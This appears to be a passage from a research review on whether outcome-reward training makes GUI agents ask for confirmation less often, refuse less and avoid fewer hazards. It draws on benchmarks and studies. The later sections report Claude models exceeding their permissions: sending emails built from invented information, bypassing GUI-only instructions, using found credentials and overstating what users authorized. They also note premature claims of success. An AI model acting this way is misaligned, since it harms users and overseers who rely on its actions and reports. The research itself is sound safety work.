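Another advantage of a separate guard is that outcome-based training of the agent doesn't change it. If the agent no longer asks for confirmation, the guard can still block a purchase. The guard adds about 1.6 seconds to each step, compared with the 3.75 seconds taken by the agent it was tested with.

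### An experiment to test the predicted decline

To test whether outcome rewards make GUI agents ask for confirmation less often, researchers could start with an agent that has learned through imitation to ask before consequential actions. They could then train copies of it on the same tasks under three conditions. In the first, nobody answers the agent's requests. In the second, a simulated user answers them and catches mistakes. In the third, the checker also fails any purchase that the user hasn't approved.

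Test tasks should come in matched versions that differ in whether the agent should ask for confirmation. In the shoe example, the agent should ask before placing an order but not before adding the shoes to a wish list. It should order without asking if the user has already approved that exact purchase. The simulated user should sometimes say no, to test whether the agent obeys.

The confirmation rate should count only the attempts in which the agent reaches the point of either asking the user or proceeding. Suppose that before training, 50 of 100 attempts reach the final click that places an order, and the agent asks for confirmation in 45 of them. After training, 90 attempts get that far, and the agent asks in 63. The agent now asks more often in total, but the confirmation rate has fallen from 90% to 70%, and orders placed without approval have risen from 5 to 27.

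With 400 such decisions per checkpoint, a fall from 90% to 85% would be about twice its standard error. Each condition would still need several training runs.

The tasks should also vary in how serious a mistake would be. If the agent stops asking about cheap, reversible purchases as it becomes more accurate, but still asks before sending money or deleting files, it may have learned when a pause is worthwhile. If it asks less often before both kinds of action, and only when nobody answers during training, the more likely explanation is that pausing lost it reward.

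## Refusal and hazard avoidance after training for task success

*Beyond Task Completion* (Kang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports the published experiment closest to this design, though it measured how often an agent avoided harm, not how often it asked for confirmation. It tested a desktop agent just before and just after reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks. The agent's success rate rose by about four and a half points, and its rate of avoiding harm fell by two, a drop that could easily be chance. Other studies found that agents became more willing to carry out harmful tasks, but some of those agents were trained only by imitation.

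### How refusing differs from asking

Suppose the browser in the running shoes example opens on a fake copy of the shop's website. *Hazard avoidance* means not entering the card number there and, ideally, ordering from the real shop instead. As when it asks for confirmation or refuses to pay with a stolen card, the agent holds back from an action that would bring it closer to finishing the task. An outcome reward gives no direct credit for holding back, so training could weaken all three habits.

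Refusal and hazard avoidance depend on recognizing harm, and an ordinary order isn't harmful. An agent that refuses every request to pay with a stolen card may therefore still order shoes without asking the user first.

Training could also remove an agent's confirmation requests without removing its refusals. Ordinary training tasks can easily contain no stolen cards or fake shops, so the agent rarely loses reward by refusing. The same tasks may include many purchases, emails and deletions, where a confirmation request can stall the attempt.

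### Harmful outcomes from harmless instructions

Kang and colleagues measured hazard avoidance with OS-BLIND, a set of 300 desktop tasks that Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) introduced in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*. Every instruction looks harmless. In 159 tasks, the danger is in the agent's surroundings, such as a phishing page or a deceptive pop-up. In the other 141, carrying out the task causes the harm, for example when the agent forwards a document that contains passwords.

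An attempt counts as harmful only if the harm occurs, for example if the agent submits a password to a phishing page rather than just opening it. For most tasks, a model judge decides whether harm occurred, using a human-written description of the possible harms.

Ding and colleagues gave each agent three tries at every task and counted the task as harmful if any try caused harm. By this measure, most agents caused harm on more than 90% of tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did on 73.0%. Each open-source agent went ahead with every task in at least one of the three tries, so their few safe results probably came mostly from failing at the task. Larger models tended to cause more harm because they were better at finishing tasks. The largest OpenCUA model did slightly better than the next largest in two categories, but Ding and colleagues attribute this to hallucinated steps, not caution.

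### Imitation with and without safety examples

Kang and colleagues built their agent, SCOPE, on Qwen3.5-9B. They generated ordinary desktop tasks with programmatic checkers, then added a hazard to some of them, such as a fake dialog box, a phishing page or a note with malicious instructions. Each task could still be completed without triggering the hazard.

The examples for imitation training included 2,199 successful attempts at ordinary tasks and 460 attempts in which the agent recognized a hazard and still completed the task safely. The researchers also selected 81 refusals by hand. They then compared different mixtures of these examples, using the same number of training steps for each:

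| Examples used for imitation | Success on OSWorld | Harm avoided on OS-BLIND |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 5.0% |
| Ordinary tasks only | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and hazards | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and a larger number of refusals | 43.2% | 66.7% |
| Ordinary tasks, hazards and refusals | 49.7% | 66.3% |

Learning ordinary tasks made the agent more capable but hardly any safer. Most of the improvement in safety came from the 81 refusal examples, which were 3% of the full set.

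However, a user who gives a harmless instruction would often want the agent to avoid the danger and still finish the job. The OS-BLIND score doesn't distinguish this from giving up, so the 66.3% may include many abandoned tasks. The hazard examples seem to help the agent keep working, since replacing them with more refusals lowered success on OSWorld by 6.5 points and left avoidance about the same.

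### What reinforcement learning changed

Kang and colleagues then used GRPO to train the agent from the last row of the table on 961 new ordinary tasks, with groups of eight attempts, at most 100 training rounds and no KL penalty.

| Measure | Before | After | Change in number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on OSWorld (361 tasks) | 49.72% | 54.17% | about 16 more |
| Harm avoided on OS-BLIND (300 tasks) | 66.3% | 64.3% | 6 fewer |

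The agent avoided harm on 199 tasks before reinforcement learning and 193 after it. If the two tests had used separate samples of tasks, the difference would have a standard error of 3.9 points, about twice the measured drop. The result is therefore compatible with both no decline and a loss of nine points. It also comes from a single training run.

A more capable agent also fails at harmful tasks less often by accident. If it used to miss the "Submit" button on a phishing page and now clicks it, its OS-BLIND score falls although it is no less careful. This effect was probably small here. The version trained only on ordinary tasks avoided harm 6.7% of the time. If SCOPE failed by accident at that rate whenever it went ahead, accidents would account for about seven of its 199 safe results. Failures on OSWorld fell by about a tenth, so greater ability might explain one of the six lost tasks.

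Kang and colleagues also define a reward that combines success with safety:

reward = task completion × safety

Task completion ranges from 0 to 1. Safety is 1 if the agent never triggers a hazard and 0 if it triggers one at any step. In the shoe example, ordering from the real shop earns 1. Entering the card number on the fake site earns 0, even if the agent later completes the order properly. Giving up also earns 0. A program checks for hazards after every step, so it catches an agent that does something dangerous and then restores the original state, which a comparison of final states would miss.

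The safety part of this formula had no effect in the reported reinforcement learning, because none of the 961 tasks had an added hazard and the reward depended only on task completion. Kang and colleagues had applied both conditions earlier, when they selected safe attempts for imitation training. Their reinforcement learning result shows what happened under an ordinary outcome reward. It does not show whether the combined reward would have increased avoidance.

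One comparison between agents also suggests that reinforcement learning need not remove caution. The ComputerRL agent, which Lai and colleagues trained with outcome rewards, avoided harm on 14.0% of OS-BLIND tasks, the highest rate among the open-source agents that Kang and colleagues compared with SCOPE. However, those agents differ in many other ways.

### Imitation can also make agents more compliant

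Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, found a much larger change without reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned three language models on demonstrations of harmless web tasks, then measured success on ordinary web tasks (WebArena-Lite) and behavior on harmful ones (WebDojo).

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
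|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.7% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4 9B | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |

All three models completed far more harmful tasks after fine-tuning, but only Llama refused fewer of them. For GLM and Qwen, the increase must have come from finishing more of the tasks they attempted.

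Even for Llama, greater ability explains much of the change. Before fine-tuning, it completed about 35% of the harmful tasks it didn't refuse, compared with 67% afterward. The drop in refusals accounts for 8 to 16 of the 38 percentage points by which the share of all harmful tasks completed rose, depending on which completion rate is used in the calculation.

The evidence for weaker refusals is more consistent in programming. Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned the same three models and two commercial ones on harmless coding tasks, and all five then refused fewer harmful requests. Gemini 2.0 Flash's refusal rate fell from 19.9% to 3.2%, while GPT-4o mini's fell only from 40.1% to 37.0%.

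Fine-tuning made the Llama web agent less likely to begin a refusal, but the agent could still produce one. Starting each of its responses with "I can't" made it refuse every harmful task on WebDojo. It also gave up on ordinary tasks more often, and its success rate on them fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. More carefully chosen opening words restored many refusals with little loss of success on ordinary tasks.

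If a GUI agent becomes more compliant during reinforcement learning, the cause may be the extra training on tasks it should simply complete, rather than the outcome reward. A useful control would be a copy of the agent given more imitation training on the same tasks instead.

### A search agent trained with outcome rewards

The clearest evidence that reinforcement learning itself can weaken safety comes from text-based search agents, not GUI agents. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama models to answer factual questions with a search tool, rewarding them for correct final answers and correctly formatted output.

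In ordinary use, the trained models refused harmful requests about as strongly as they had before training. In a test designed to bypass the initial refusal, however, they sent more harmful search queries than the original models did, and often followed the first with several more. The safety score for the queries was up to about 70% lower than before training.

In two models tracked over 200 training steps, accuracy on ordinary questions rose while the safety of searches under the test condition fell. The researchers attribute this to training favoring queries that closely match the question, because those tend to find the answer. When a request is harmful, a closely matching query is harmful too. GRPO lowered search safety more than PPO did.

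A GUI agent could likewise keep refusing openly harmful instructions while becoming less careful once it has started a task. Ding and colleagues found that agents with safety training mostly refuse within the first few steps and rarely reconsider later. A test of only openly harmful instructions would miss this change. OS-BLIND is more likely to detect it because the harm in its tasks becomes apparent as the agent works.

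### Pursuing a goal regardless of the situation

*Blind goal-directedness* is closer to a failure to ask. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Just Do It!?*, use the term for a tendency to pursue the user's goal whether or not it is safe, feasible or sensible in context. Their benchmark has 90 desktop tasks, divided equally among three kinds of problem:

| Problem | Example | What a careful agent would notice |
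|---|---|---|
| Harmful context | Post the contents of a text file as a comment | The file contains a death threat |
| Ambiguity | Run the script that tidies a folder | There are two scripts, and one deletes every file |
| Contradictory or impossible goal | Protect confidential files by giving everyone full access | The change would expose the files |

The ambiguous tasks are the most relevant to pausing, because the agent could inspect the scripts or ask the user which one to run. Agents often guessed from the file names instead.

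A model judge decided separately whether the agent intended to take the unwanted action and whether it completed that action. This avoids a weakness of OS-BLIND, which gives an agent that tries to cause harm and fails the same score as one that doesn't try. The judge agreed with human annotators 93.75% of the time.

Across nine models, the average rate of blind goal-directedness was 80.8%. These are the results for six of them:

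| Model | Showed blind goal-directedness | Carried out the unwanted action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 63.3% | 38.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.5% | 35.5% |
| Computer-Use-Preview | 73.3% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.4% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.4% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5 | 85.5% | 45.5% |

Qwen2.5-7B carried out the fewest unwanted actions of these six models, but only because it often failed at what it attempted. It showed blind goal-directedness as often as GPT-4.1.

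Shayegani and colleagues found that the models trained specifically for computer use (the first three in the table) were less blindly goal-driven than the general-purpose ones. On ambiguous tasks, the rate of this behavior was 60.0% for OpenAI's Computer-Use-Preview and 86.6% for GPT-5. This suggests that training an agent to operate software does not always make it more reckless.

But these are unrelated models, and safety training like OpenAI's for Operator could lower the rate even if rewards for task success raised it. With 90 tasks, the overall difference between Computer-Use-Preview and GPT-5 is also only about twice its standard error.

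Instructions helped somewhat. A prompt to consider safety, feasibility and context lowered the average from 80.8% to 65.2%, and one to stop and reflect before each action lowered it to 61.4%.

### Actions without permission in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 for a similar problem before releasing it in February 2026. The company altered GUI tasks so that the intended solution was impossible, then recorded whether the model worked around the obstacle without asking for approval. Opus 4.6 did this more often than earlier models and, unlike them, kept doing it when the system prompt discouraged it.

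In one task, the user wanted to forward an email that wasn't in the inbox. Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote the email from invented information and sent it. When another task referred to a code repository that didn't exist, the model created one. It also bypassed broken web pages by running code, despite instructions to use only the GUI.

However, Opus 4.6 was more careful than Opus 4.5 in some ways. In the same GUI tests, it was slightly less likely to take the most blatant shortcuts, such as getting past a login with credentials it had found. In coding tests, it checked its work more thoroughly and avoided destructive actions more consistently.

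Models also seemed less likely to refuse harmful requests in a GUI. In a small pilot study, Opus 4.6 used a spreadsheet program to help with some harmful requests that it refused, or helped with much less often, in text conversations. Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. Anthropic concluded that its standard alignment training was probably less effective in GUI settings. A model's refusal rate in chat may therefore overstate how often it refuses as a GUI agent.

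Later models did not always become more reckless as they became more capable. Claude Mythos Preview followed in April 2026. When the prompt discouraged shortcuts, it exploited them in 3.8% of GUI tests, compared with 31.6% for Opus 4.6, according to *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Mythos #3* that refusals of malicious computer-use requests rose from 87% to 94%.

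Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on computer-use safety, but still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model tested. That result combines coding and computer use, without the extra safeguards Anthropic applies in its products. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2.

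Models have also exceeded their permissions outside tests designed to provoke this. During internal use, Anthropic found rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around broken permission controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. These and related cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored and were not specific to GUIs. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Submitting a form is a typical GUI action, although an agent can also do it through code.

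Anthropic's review of transcripts from the training of Opus 4.6 is better evidence of which training stage produced the behavior than these observations of finished models. Over-eager behavior was among the most common problems in the reinforcement learning transcripts, which also included at least a few premature claims of success and failures to refuse likely misuse. But Anthropic notes that many of these behaviors were still changing during training, and the review doesn't show whether training was making them more or less common.
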